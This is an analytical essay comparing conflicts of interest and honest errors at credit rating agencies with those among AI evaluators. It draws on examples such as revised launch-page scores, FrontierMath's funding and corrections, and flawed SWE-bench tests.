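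AI evaluators publish far fewer results by a fixed procedure than rating agencies did, so nobody can yet repeat the study of the 916 CDOs for AI evaluations. An investigator can still sort individual departures by whether the evaluator disclosed them, whether it already knew the result when it made them, and whom they favoured. A disclosed change made before the result was known is usually a new method. The most suspicious departure is an undisclosed change that the evaluator made after a disappointing result and that improved it.

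ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, are an example of a disclosed difference. The higher score came from OpenAI's adapter, the harness that keeps the model's hidden reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness.

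There are good reasons to think the higher score measures something real. The adapter uses features that OpenAI offers to any developer. Extra spending doesn't explain the result either, because the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, less than the standard run's $26,098. The timing weakens the case somewhat, since OpenAI has criticised the standard harness, citing an earlier model's low score. But ARC Prize published both scores on launch day, so readers could judge the difference.

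Many readers didn't see the caveat. The comparison that circulated put Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score came from the standard harness. The Next Web also printed this comparison without the caveat. Astra seemed to lead by 92 points, though the lead was 55 when both models used the same harness. Nobody had hidden anything, but 37 points of the apparent improvement came from the change of method.

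### The changing scores in Astra's launch post

OpenAI's revisions to Astra's launch post on September 3, 2026 are harder to classify. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the page. The table shows the largest changes. Fable 5.1 is a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. A lower hallucination rate is better.

| Model and test | First copy (2:23 pm) | About 5:20 pm | Next day |
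|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol, ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Astra's own mathematics score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Fable 5.1 went from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then to 14.6. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the software and the run. It said the fixes were meant to give its best estimate of how the available models perform.

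OpenAI made these changes after it knew the results, and readers learned of them from a reporter. That puts the changes in the suspicious group on two of the three counts, but the third, their direction, is less clear. The Next Web thought the pattern ran mostly one way. Forlini lists nine changed scores, including a small gain in Astra's coding score, a higher ARC-AGI-3 score than in the draft sent to journalists, and increases for two Anthropic models on a medical test. Six of the changes favoured OpenAI's models over Anthropic's or raised an OpenAI score, and three did the opposite. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, at least six of nine would have favoured OpenAI about 25% of the time. OpenAI also reversed several of the changes within about a day, including the most flattering one for Astra.

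So the revisions are weak evidence of bias, though they show how much freedom a developer has on launch day. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that scores often move in the last hours because the model version, settings and grading are still changing. He would like companies to report what changed when they revise a score. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical and pointed out that developers can quickly rerun a test under different conditions to get a better number.

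OpenAI had said that its figures represented available models, but the revised figure of 11.5% for Sol on ExploitBench came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. By that standard the original 5.5% was the right figure, and OpenAI said it was looking into restoring it.

The hallucination rate can't be checked in this way. Reuel and Hardy found that the system card gave barely any details about the test and left out the number of questions. If each run had used a separate random set of 200 questions, a fall from 4.2% to 2% would be about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 5,000 questions, it would be more than six standard errors, and something about the method or the model must have changed.

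OpenAI also states on the page that its scores are the maximum at any effort level, so choosing the best of several results is part of its method. A developer that follows such a rule has not departed from its stated method, but picking the maximum still biases its scores upward. OpenAI usually takes scores for rivals' models from published leaderboards, which may use a different rule.

The main cases can be set side by side.

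| Departure | Disclosed when made? | Made after the result was known? | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P's additions to its model's AAA share | Not for each deal | Yes | Mostly favoured issuers |
| Moody's looser Aaa limit | Only some issuers knew | No, it applied to later deals | Favoured issuers |
| Moody's decision to keep the CPDO ratings | No | Yes | Favoured issuers and Moody's |
| ARC-AGI-3 score with OpenAI's adapter | Yes | Unclear | Favoured OpenAI |
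| Revisions to Astra's launch post | No | Yes | Mixed |

Moody's looser limit passes the test of timing because the committee set it before analysts rated the deals it applied to. But the committee already knew that the company was losing business because of the published limit. An evaluator can change its method because past results were disappointing, even if it hasn't seen the next one.

### Changing the rules of a safety framework

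A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. It is the nearest thing in AI to a rating agency's default standards, and a departure from it could matter much more than a two-point difference in a score on a launch page.

Suppose a framework requires extra security once a model can complete half of a set of 100 hacking tasks, and a new model completes 55. The developer's staff review the tasks and remove 12 they consider unrealistic. If the model solved all 12, its score falls to 43 out of 88, or 49%, and the extra security is no longer required. The staff may be right about every task. But if they had looked equally hard at the tasks the model failed, and found unrealistic ones at the same rate, the score would have stayed near 55%. To tell whether a conflict of interest influenced the removals,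 an outsider should check which tasks the staff reviewed as well as their reasons for removing the 12.

The developer could also leave the score alone and raise the threshold. If it announces the change before anyone has tested the model, the result can be judged against the new threshold, even if critics dislike it. If it makes the change after a score of 55%, outsiders can learn very little about that model from the new threshold, even if the developer fully discloses the change. A record of past changes would help outsiders judge its motives. A developer that has also tightened its rules after a reassuring score, to its own disadvantage, has a better claim to be correcting its method in good faith.

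Preregistration, in which an evaluator records its method before seeing results, would settle most arguments about when the method was chosen, but it wouldn't help with vague wording. If a framework forbids releasing a model that gives "meaningful" help to an attacker but never defines "meaningful", the developer and its critics can both claim to be following the text.

### When there is no fixed method to depart from

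Vague methods are the most common obstacle to using this sign in AI. To recompute a result, an outsider needs to know the questions or how many there were, the model version, the harness, the number of attempts, the grading rule and the pass mark. None of the developers' reports on chemical and biological tests specified what evidence would have overturned the conclusion, so an outsider has no stated standard to check it against. Departures are therefore easier to detect when an evaluator has a precise method than when it has hardly any, and finding none may only mean that the method was vague.

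Commercial pressure can also shape the method itself. When S&P was updating its CDO model in 2004, the head of the group set goals that included better results for some types of CDO, to win market share. S&P planned to release the new version after July 11, 2005. According to the Department of Justice, it slowed the release after an investment bank complained that the new model would cost S&P business. An analyst who followed the old model exactly during the delay would not have departed from the stated method, even though the bank's complaint had helped keep that method in use.

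Sticking to a stated method is not always right, because tests become too easy or models learn to cheat on them. An evaluator that kept an outdated token cap on its hacking tests for consistency would follow its stated method but make newer models look safer than they are.

A change of method is easier to trust if the evaluator runs the old and new methods on the same model and publishes both scores, as ARC Prize did for Astra. Readers can then see how much of an improvement came from the model and how much from the new rules. They still have to decide which score answers their question. On a test for dangerous capabilities, it will usually be the higher score, because a poor harness can cause a low one.

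## Whether leniency rises with funding

An outsider can look for departures from an evaluator's method only if the evaluator has stated one, and AI evaluators often haven't. Funding offers another test, which works even when the method is vague. If an evaluator favours the developers that pay it, those that pay more should get more lenient results. Economists have run this test on credit ratings several times. It is harder to run in AI, mainly because hardly anyone except the parties to the contracts knows how much the developers paid.

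### Why a slope is more informative than a gap

A paid and an unpaid evaluator can reach different results because their methods and access differ. Measuring whether leniency rises with funding also involves comparing clients of the same evaluator, and that evaluator's habits affect all its clients alike.

The usual regression is close to the error equation given earlier:

R = q + a + bF + e

Here q is the model's quality, a is the evaluator's general leniency, and the other terms mean the same as before. Economists estimate the slope, b, while letting q differ for every model and a for every evaluator. They call q and a fixed effects.

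In this invented example, evaluator B marks everyone five points too low, and each $1 million adds one point to a result.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Model X, true score 70 | 74 (paid $4 million) | 66 (paid $1 million) |
| Model Y, true score 60 | 61 (paid $1 million) | 59 (paid $4 million) |

A scores X 13 points above Y, and B scores X 7 points above Y, a difference of 6 points. X paid A $3 million more than Y did and paid B $3 million less, a difference of $6 million. The slope is therefore one point per $1 million, which is correct. The quality of the models and B's strictness both cancel out, and the calculation doesn't use the true scores.

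The example works because both evaluators tested both models. If each evaluator had tested only its own client, a developer with a large budget and a very good model would look like one that had bought a good score.

Specialisation is harder to control for. Suppose money has no effect, but A built its harness around models like X, and this adds six points to X's score at A but not at other evaluators. The table would show the same six-point difference. X's developer would also have a good reason to give A most of its business, so the high score would lead to the funding instead of resulting from it. Fixed effects for models and evaluators don't remove this problem, because it comes from how well a particular model suits a particular evaluator's harness.

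### Efing and Hau's deal ratings

Efing and Hau studied 672 deals from 1999 to 2011, most of them European mortgage securities. They counted each agency's ratings of a deal separately, which gave 1,404 observations. CDOs were a small part of the market they drew on, so their study is only indirect evidence about the CDO ratings.

They first had to turn the ratings of a deal's many tranches into one number. Efing and Hau estimated how much extra interest investors demanded for each rating, compared with AAA, after allowing for such things as the date and the length of the loan. The extra was 26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for an A rating, 78 for BBB and 261 for junk. They then averaged these figures over the whole deal:

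deal rating = sum over tranches of (share of the deal × extra interest for its rating)

A lower figure is better for the issuer. For a deal that is 90% AAA, 6% A and 4% BBB, the deal rating is 0.06 × 26 + 0.04 × 78 = 4.7 basis points. If the agency raised the BBB tranche to A, the figure would fall to 0.10 × 26 = 2.6. Measuring only the size of the AAA tranche would miss this favour.

The study measured how much business the issuer gave the agency by the face value of everything the issuer sold and the agency rated from six months before the deal to six months after. This measures business volume, not fees. The regression controlled for guarantees, cash reserves, late payments on the underlying loans, the number of tranches, the kind and nationality of the debt, and anything constant about each issuer.

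Issuers that gave an agency more business got better ratings from it. The slope was −0.285 on logarithmic scales, with a standard error of 0.083. Doubling the business went with a deal rating about 18% lower (1 − 2^−0.285), where lower is better, with a 95% interval from roughly 8% to 27%. Efing and Hau report a reduction of 41%, or 4 basis points on an average deal, when business rises by one standard deviation, which is slightly more than a fourfold increase. That figure treats a change in logarithms as a percentage. The exact conversion gives about a third, or 3.5 basis points, which is still a large effect.

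Efing and Hau's comparison of the agencies' biggest clients with all their clients suggests that large clients did not simply have better securities.

| Agency | Share of deal rated below AAA, all deals | Same, top 5% of clients | Loans 90 days late, all deals | Same, top 5% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | 33.1% | 24.5% | 1.24% | 1.55% |
| S&P | 35.0% | 26.9% | 1.60% | 2.19% |
| Fitch | 24.2% | 16.8% | 1.58% | 2.03% |

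The biggest clients got larger AAA tranches even though more of their borrowers were behind on payments and their deals had less bond insurance. Their deals were larger, which might have spread the risk better, but controlling for size barely changed the slope. Adding issuer fixed effects made the slope steeper, from −0.195 to −0.285, when it should have become flatter if the big issuers had earned their ratings by being better issuers.

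The favours were larger where they were harder to notice. The regression's coefficients imply that doubling the business improved the deal rating by about 5% for a deal with two tranches and about 36% for one with ten. The improvement was about 28% during the credit boom of 2004 to 2006, compared with 11% in ordinary years. In an earlier version of the study, from 2013, Efing and Hau found that favours were twice as large for the riskiest tenth of deals. In that version, the relationship between business and ratings was statistically significant only in the boom years, so the evidence from ordinary years is weaker.

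These patterns fit a conflict of interest well. An agency can most easily get away with leniency on complex deals, and in a boom it has little reason to fear that a default will expose it. But complex deals also leave more room for honest disagreement between agencies, and issuers can take their business to whichever agency happens to be lenient about their kind of deal. Adding a separate constant for each agency made no real difference to the slope, but it can't control for an agency's honest leniency towards one kind of product. The measure of business also includes the six months after the deal, so a good rating could have won some of the business that appears to explain it. Efing and Hau also tried windows that were longer or covered only the period after the deal, but these don't settle whether the business or the rating came first.

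There is some direct evidence that commercial interests reached the people setting standards. Efing and Hau quote the US government's complaint against S&P, which describes a 2004 memorandum that gave client relationship managers a role in discussing rating criteria. Together with the slope, this makes favouritism the more likely explanation, though ratings shopping probably accounts for some of the 18%.

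### Large issuers, side business and shareholders

He, Qian and Strahan found in a 2011 paper that rating agencies gave AAA ratings to larger parts of mortgage deals when the issuer had a large market share. In a 2012 paper, they found that investors demanded higher interest on mortgage securities from such issuers. Investors seem to have trusted these issuers' ratings less.

Efing and Hau point out an innocent explanation. Ratings are supposed to measure the chance of default, but investors also particularly dislike securities that default in a general slump. If large issuers sold more of these securities, investors would have demanded more interest even if every rating was accurate. Market share is also a crude measure, because it doesn't distinguish an agency that gets most of an issuer's business from one that gets little.

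Rating agencies can also sell issuers other services, such as consulting. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used Indian data on what issuers paid for these services. Agencies gave higher ratings to issuers that bought them, and the difference grew with the amount paid. Among companies with the same rating, those that had paid for these services defaulted more often.

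The defaults make this study persuasive, because better information about paying clients could explain their higher ratings but not their extra defaults. The study also has data on actual payments, whereas Efing and Hau had only volumes. It is the closest precedent for an AI evaluator such as Apollo that sells monitoring tools as well as evaluations.

The pressure on a rating agency to earn money can change even when the way it is paid doesn't. Moody's became a separately listed company in 2000. In *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014) compared its ratings with those of S&P, whose parent company was listed throughout. After the listing, Moody's ratings became more favourable to issuers relative to S&P's, and Kedia and colleagues found little sign that they had become more informative. This evidence comes from one agency, and anything else that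 changed at Moody's around 2000 could have contributed. The same kind of limitation applies to the evidence from S&P's switch to charging issuers in 1974, when its ratings rose most on the bonds likely to bring in high fees.

### What the AI funding map lacks

No published study seems to have measured whether AI evaluators are more lenient towards developers that pay them more. The closest work, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organizations that ran them and to those organizations' funders. Outside organizations ran about 166 of the evaluations, or roughly two per card; the other 68% were internal. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some take money from developers they help evaluate. Their funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than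 would be expected by chance.

Testing whether leniency rises with funding requires the amount of each payment and a measure of how lenient each result was. The map shows only which evaluators are connected to which funders, and it covers only what both sides disclose. Concentrated funding makes the test harder still, because if most evaluators depend on the same few funders, there is little variation in funding to compare with the variation in results.

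Epoch AI is unusually open for an evaluator, and its funding page gives the dollar amounts of most of its larger donations. For its work with developers, however, the page lists only the client, year and subject, and omits the most important figure, how much each developer paid. The page also lists a small pilot project for Anthropic in 2024. Counting Anthropic as a fourth client barely changes the comparison of GPQA Diamond scores, with an average gap of 1.25 points for Epoch's clients and 1.0 point for the other developers. But this comparison treats a small pilot and the commission for a whole benchmark as equal amounts of money.

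If the fees did become public, analysts would still have to allow for the extra testing that larger fees buy. Suppose 30% of attacks on a model succeed in a $50,000 evaluation, and 45% succeed in a $200,000 evaluation with more staff and more tokens. Honest evaluators would then appear less lenient as fees rose, which could hide a real bias toward leniency. On a capability test, the extra effort would raise the score and look like a favour to the developer. The share of an evaluator's income that comes from one developer is probably a better measure of the conflict than the fee, because a $200,000 contract matters much more to a firm with $400,000 in revenue than to one with $20 million.

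### A simulated evaluator that charges for tests

With so little data, some researchers have turned to simulation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI market with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders and 51 groups of customers. Each run lasts 40 rounds, which represent months. In some runs the developers follow fixed rules, and in others language models play the developers, the regulator and the funders.

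In the "evaluator capture" version, the evaluator becomes a company that sells its services to the developers it ranks. A developer can pay to submit several versions of its model and keep the best score. Paying developers also learn early how new benchmarks weight different skills.

Dave and colleagues first checked whether this concentrated the market. They used the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and about 0.17 for six equal firms. In 30 rule-based runs, the index rose by 0.041 on average, but a change that large would appear by chance about one time in five. In two runs with language models, it fell by 0.029. Dave and colleagues say neither effect is established.

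The average gap between a model's published scores and its customers' satisfaction widened in both language-model runs, by 0.011 and 0.008. This was the expected direction, but if the change had no effect, the gap would still widen in both runs a quarter of the time.

More runs would settle what happens in the simulation, but not whether funding biases real evaluators. The simulated evaluator never scores more leniently to please a client. It sells extra attempts and information, so any inflated scores come from selection and from better preparation by the developers. The simulation is more useful for studying whether rich developers gain an advantage from a service that is open to everyone at the same price, which the slope does not measure.

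### Money that is not a fee

In July 2025, xAI paid Epoch to test its model Grok 4 on Tier 4, the hardest FrontierMath problems, and also gave it compute credits. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the model solved one of the 48 problems (2%). Network errors and timeouts affected eight problems, and Epoch generally counted those as failures. A lenient evaluator could have left them out or waited for a better connection.

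Epoch handled failed runs more generously for DeepSeek, which does not appear among its clients, than for Google. When the service hosting DeepSeek-V3.2 kept failing, Epoch took a random sample of 100 problems from the easier tiers and retried them until they all finished. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it retried at least ten times and then marked the remaining 3% of problems in those tiers wrong. These choices probably reflect deadlines and technical trouble, and they had little effect on the scores, but a bias towards clients would have produced the opposite pattern.

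Access is valuable too. The regression could in principle count METR's free tokens at their market price, but permission to test an unreleased model has no market price.

Putting a fund between the payer and the evaluator removes only part of the dependence. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. A separate trust pays for the board, but Meta tops up the trust periodically, so the board still relies on Meta's willingness to keep adding money.

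Grants funded by a developer's shareholders can connect an evaluator to that developer. Coefficient Giving has given Epoch about $47.8 million since 2022, based on figures from Epoch's funding page. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, identifies Coefficient Giving's main funder as Good Ventures, the philanthropic vehicle of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and estimates that this source has supplied 30 to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research. The estimate is rough, but the concentration of funding is not in dispute. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, who led the company's first large funding round in 2021 and gave Epoch $600,000 in 2025.

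Such a connection could push an evaluator towards leniency or towards alarm. A shareholder gains if Anthropic's models look good, but these donors fund safety research because they worry about AI, and they may welcome an alarming result about any model, including Anthropic's. They may also never express a preference. One could test for a bias by checking whether evaluators with these grants favour Anthropic over its rivals more than evaluators with other funders do. That comparison wouldn't detect a bias towards alarm about all models.

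Expected income from future contracts is the hardest funding to measure. Suppose an evaluator earns $100,000 from one developer this year and sees an even chance of a $1 million contract next year. Its expected income from the developer is $600,000, and a regression on this year's fees would miss most of it. An evaluator that has never worked for a developer may be especially eager to please it. If evaluators are as lenient with potential clients as with existing ones, leniency won't rise with current fees, even though money is causing it. Including the six months after each deal helped Efing and Hau capture some of this expected business, but it also made cause and effect harder to separate.

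### FrontierMath as a worked diagnosis

FrontierMath has had a secret funder, a disputed score and many errors. These problems have different causes, though it is easy to blame the funding for all three.

OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns them and has the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but got permission only shortly before OpenAI unveiled o3 in December. Epoch did not explain until January 2025 who owned the problems and who could see them.

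OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2.0%. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and The Decoder reports that they did not know OpenAI was involved. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch later added that the contract would have let it tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, so the secrecy was partly OpenAI's choice and partly Epoch's own failure.

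Late disclosure is good evidence that the funding influenced how Epoch communicated. It is much weaker evidence about the score, because Epoch did not run the test. OpenAI tested its own model on problems it had the answers to. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the material. OpenAI staff denied using the material to develop o3.

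In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* puts the result at about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems, since OpenAI's test had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290. The difference in problems can't be the main reason if Epoch's 290 included OpenAI's 180. OpenAI's run solved about 45 problems and Epoch's solved about 29, so even if all 29 were among the 180, OpenAI's run solved about 16 more.

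The remaining possible explanations for the gap are the harness, the computing power and the model itself, since OpenAI had used a prerelease version. OpenAI's announcement had also included a second score of 10% or less, close to what Epoch found. The 25.2% was probably a real result from a setup that customers couldn't buy. OpenAI chose to feature that score, which didn't require any leniency from Epoch.

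Epoch published a score 15 points below the one in OpenAI's marketing, which it would probably not have done if OpenAI's money had made it lenient. But the dispute over disclosure had already put Epoch's independence in doubt, so it had a strong reason to look strict. Its behaviour under scrutiny may not show how it would have treated a funder nobody knew about.

The lower score also doesn't rule out training on the problems, which would have raised both scores. The 50 problems with withheld solutions could help detect this, but there are so few that a model that solved about a quarter of the problems would have to score roughly 13 points lower on those 50 than on the others for the difference to be statistically significant.

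The benchmark's errors emerged more slowly. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, it had second reviewers check a random sample of the problems, and they found that about one in 20 needed correction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a second version the next month, and the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

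According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores rose "across the board" and the rankings stayed similar, as one would expect from wrong answers in the key. If a third of the answers were wrong, even a perfect mathematician would score only 67%. The errors had made every developer's models look worse, including those of OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark. They are one of the clearest cases of honest error in AI evaluation, because an evaluator trying to please OpenAI would not have chosen them.

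The corrections need separate scrutiny because OpenAI also paid Epoch for a FrontierMath data audit in 2026. OpenAI stood to benefit from higher scores, but so did its rivals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark with 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on Tier 4. Corrections that favoured OpenAI should have raised its models' scores relative to the others.

A smaller correction in January 2026 benefited only OpenAI. Epoch found mistakes in two Tier 4 problems, and all five model configurations that gained from the fixes were versions of GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. Epoch applied the same rule to all models. It regraded old answers to one problem and, for the other, re-ran every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. OpenAI may have been the only one to benefit because it had the best models at the time.

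A funder that holds the solutions can also benefit in a subtler way, by looking through the problems its model failed and reporting those where the answer key is wrong. Its rivals can't do the same. The evaluator could correct every reported mistake fairly and still favour the funder, because nobody had reported the mistakes that hurt the others. Nothing public shows that this happened in January. The later audit guarded against this bias better because reviewers checked the whole benchmark instead of waiting for a developer to complain.

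## Errors on new and familiar capabilities

The wrong answers in FrontierMath lasted about a year and a half before Epoch corrected them. Honest mistakes like these should be most common on new tests, where few people have had time to find them. So if an evaluator's errors are worse on new subjects than on familiar ones, that is another sign of honest error, and checking for it requires no information about fees.

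Honest errors should also favour the developer in some cases and count against it in others, while errors from a conflict of interest should keep favouring the developer, even on capabilities that evaluators have measured for years. In this invented example, both causes contribute to the errors.

| Subject | Leniency on four tests (points) | Average leniency | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
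| New | +12, −10, +9, −7 | +1 | 9.5 |
| Familiar | +3, +2, +4, +3 | +3 | 3 |

The errors on the new subject are about three times as large as those on the familiar one, but they nearly cancel out. They are so scattered that the average has a standard error of 5.6 points, which is too large to detect a bias of three points. On the familiar subject, the standard error is 0.4 points, and the same bias would be obvious. The familiar subject is the better place to look for a conflict, as long as the method used there doesn't itself bias the results.

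### Thirty years of ratings

Rating agencies said that a grade meant the same thing for every kind of bond. *Credit Ratings Across Asset Classes* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund, 2017) tested this claim using Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. The table gives some of the results, taken from a summary by the Review of Finance, which published the study. The accuracy ratio measures how well Moody's ranked bonds from safe to risky, and random ratings would score about zero.

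| Kind of bond | A-rated bonds that defaulted | Downgrades minus upgrades, A-rated bonds | Accuracy ratio, all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate | 0.51% | +12.4 points | 0.40 |
| Municipal | 0% | −48.1 points | 0.44 |
| Sovereign | 0% | −17.7 points | 0.36 |
| Financial companies | 4.13% | −2.3 points | 0.30 |
| Structured products | 26.97% | +36.4 points | 0.16 |

Structured products, which include mortgage bonds and CDOs, defaulted 53 times as often as corporate bonds with the same grade. Moody's graded municipal bonds, which cities and other local bodies issue, too harshly. None in the sample defaulted, and upgrades far outnumbered downgrades.

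Cornaggia and colleagues think conflicts of interest explain a large part of the rating errors, even though errors in both directions look like honest error. Their reason is that the most generous ratings went to the products that earned the agencies the most. In 2005, rating structured products brought in 2.5 times as much as rating corporate bonds, but by 2009 corporate bonds brought in more. The differences between kinds of bond were greatest from 2007 to 2010 but also appeared in other years, and they remained after adjusting for each bond's issue date, size, interest rate and maturity.

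The match with revenue is suggestive, but with only five broad classes of bond, the most lucrative class would also be the most leniently rated one time in five by chance. In their abstract, Cornaggia and colleagues offer both the agencies' incentives and real differences in the bonds' risks as explanations.

They reject the idea that agencies were lenient on structured products because the products were hard to assess. Municipal and sovereign bonds are hard to assess too, since their issuers follow different accounting standards, yet Moody's was least generous to them. This is a fair answer to the argument about difficulty, but it doesn't address novelty. Moody's had many decades of experience with municipal bonds and only a few years with CDOs made of mortgage bonds.

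The accuracy ratios also suggest that uniform generosity to issuers was not the whole problem. If Moody's had been equally generous to every structured product, the products would have kept the same order from safe to risky, and the accuracy ratio would have stayed high. A ratio of 0.16 means that Moody's either measured these products badly or favoured some of them much more than others.

Neither explanation accounts for the municipal bonds. Their issuers also paid for ratings, so raters who wanted to please them should have been lenient. Thirty years should have been long enough to correct an honest mistake.

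### What the mortgage ratings left out

One way to tell whether a subject was too new to measure is to check whether anyone could have measured it better at the time. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010) did this in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* for 3,144 mortgage bond deals from 2001 to 2007, which contained 12.1 million loans.

Ashcraft and colleagues built a deliberately simple model to predict how many of a deal's loans would be in serious trouble after a year, usually because the borrower was at least 90 days behind. The model used facts such as the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and recent local house prices. Moody's model used the same main facts. To avoid hindsight, they re-estimated their model for each half-year of deals, using only data up to three months before the half-year began. They then tested whether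 its predictions added any information to the ratings.

Among deals with the same rating structure, those with a 10% higher predicted default rate had 8% to 15% more early defaults. The predictions should have added nothing to the ratings, because the agencies had all the information behind them and more. Deals with many low-documentation loans, where the borrower gave little proof of income, did even worse than the model predicted. Both patterns appeared in every year's deals from 2001 onwards, including years when few mortgages were going bad.

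The simple model was almost always better than the ratings at explaining which deals had more early defaults. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the agencies, because Ashcraft and colleagues designed their model to predict early defaults, while the agencies cared about losses over a bond's whole life.

These errors were avoidable, and the agencies still made them after seven years of experience. That weakens the defence that mortgage bonds were too new to rate well. It doesn't show why the agencies gave the information too little weight. They could have been careless, overconfident in their analysts' judgement or keen to keep issuers happy.

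The timing doesn't show whether the cause was a conflict of interest or honest error either. For loans of a given risk, the agencies required more protection for AAA tranches each year until the end of 2004. Between early 2005 and mid-2007, that protection fell by 13 percentage points of the deal for subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). The fall came at the peak of the business, when a conflict of interest should have been strongest. But a conflict doesn't explain why the agencies had grown stricter in the years before, when the business was also expanding.

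Slow learning could explain both movements. Early defaults were high on loans from 2001 and 2002 and low on those from 2003 to 2005, so an agency that reacted late would first have tightened its standards and then loosened them. Ashcraft and colleagues say their results are not conclusive about incentives.

Even the degree to which the AAA ratings of mortgage bonds were wrong is disputed. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* puts the average loss on AAA mortgage securities at 2.3% up to 2013 and calls their misrating "modest". That loss is small for such a severe crash but large by Moody's standard, which was an expected loss of less than 0.0016% over five years. If the bonds lost 2.3% in a housing crash and nothing otherwise, they would have met that standard only if the chance of a crash was below 0.0016/2.3, or about 1 in 1,400. CDOs made from the riskier tranches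 of these bonds did far worse.

### Why novelty does not separate the causes

Immature methods would make an agency accurate on old products and lenient on new ones, but so could a conflict of interest, because new products often bring high fees and make leniency hard to detect. Ashcraft and colleagues describe several economic models in which an agency weighs current fees against the damage to its reputation if someone detects its leniency. In these models, ratings are most inflated when business is booming or when much of the agency's income comes from complex products. Efing and Hau found that issuers got larger favours on complex deals, which fits this account.

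In the error equation, both b and F can be larger for a new product. Suppose an agency earns $1 million from a familiar product and shifts its rating by one point per $1 million, which gives one point of leniency. It earns $3 million from a new product and can shift that rating by two points per $1 million because the method is vague, which gives six points of leniency. An outsider who assumed that conflicts affect all products equally would attribute five of those six points to poor methods.

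Selection adds to the problem because the better of two honest results is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average. If honest ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points on a familiar product and 10 points on a new one, a client who picks the better of two ratings gains an average of 1.1 points on the familiar product and 5.6 on the new one. The published errors are then one-sided and largest on new products, even though every rater was honest.

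The inference can also fail on familiar subjects, because honest errors there don't always cancel out. Wang and Weitzner (2024) measured rating agencies' optimism by comparing their forecasts of credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay) with the consensus forecast. When the agencies became more optimistic, they issued higher ratings, although their forecasts did not predict future spreads. Investors who bought bonds at these times earned poor returns.

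The agencies' optimism also rose when their head economists' own property went up in value. This makes honest error the more likely explanation, since an issuer's fees have no obvious effect on the price of an economist's house. Agencies have rated corporate debt for a long time, yet an optimistic mood could still raise many ratings at once. A researcher who saw only the ratings might easily have blamed the issuers' fees.

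### Mistakes in established coding tests

Fixing software is one of the most familiar subjects in AI evaluation. In SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, a model reads a description of a real bug and writes a fix, which hidden tests then check. Some of those tests were faulty. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 good ones as SWE-bench Verified.

Many faults remained even after this review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). The most common flaw was tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description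 never mentioned.

These flaws make models look worse than they are. If the 82 problems were impossible and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left for real improvement.

A second problem, contamination, makes models look better than they are. The bugs and their fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. OpenAI got its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the original fix or the exact details of some problems from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If it solved all 31 from memory, contamination raised its score by 6.2 points.

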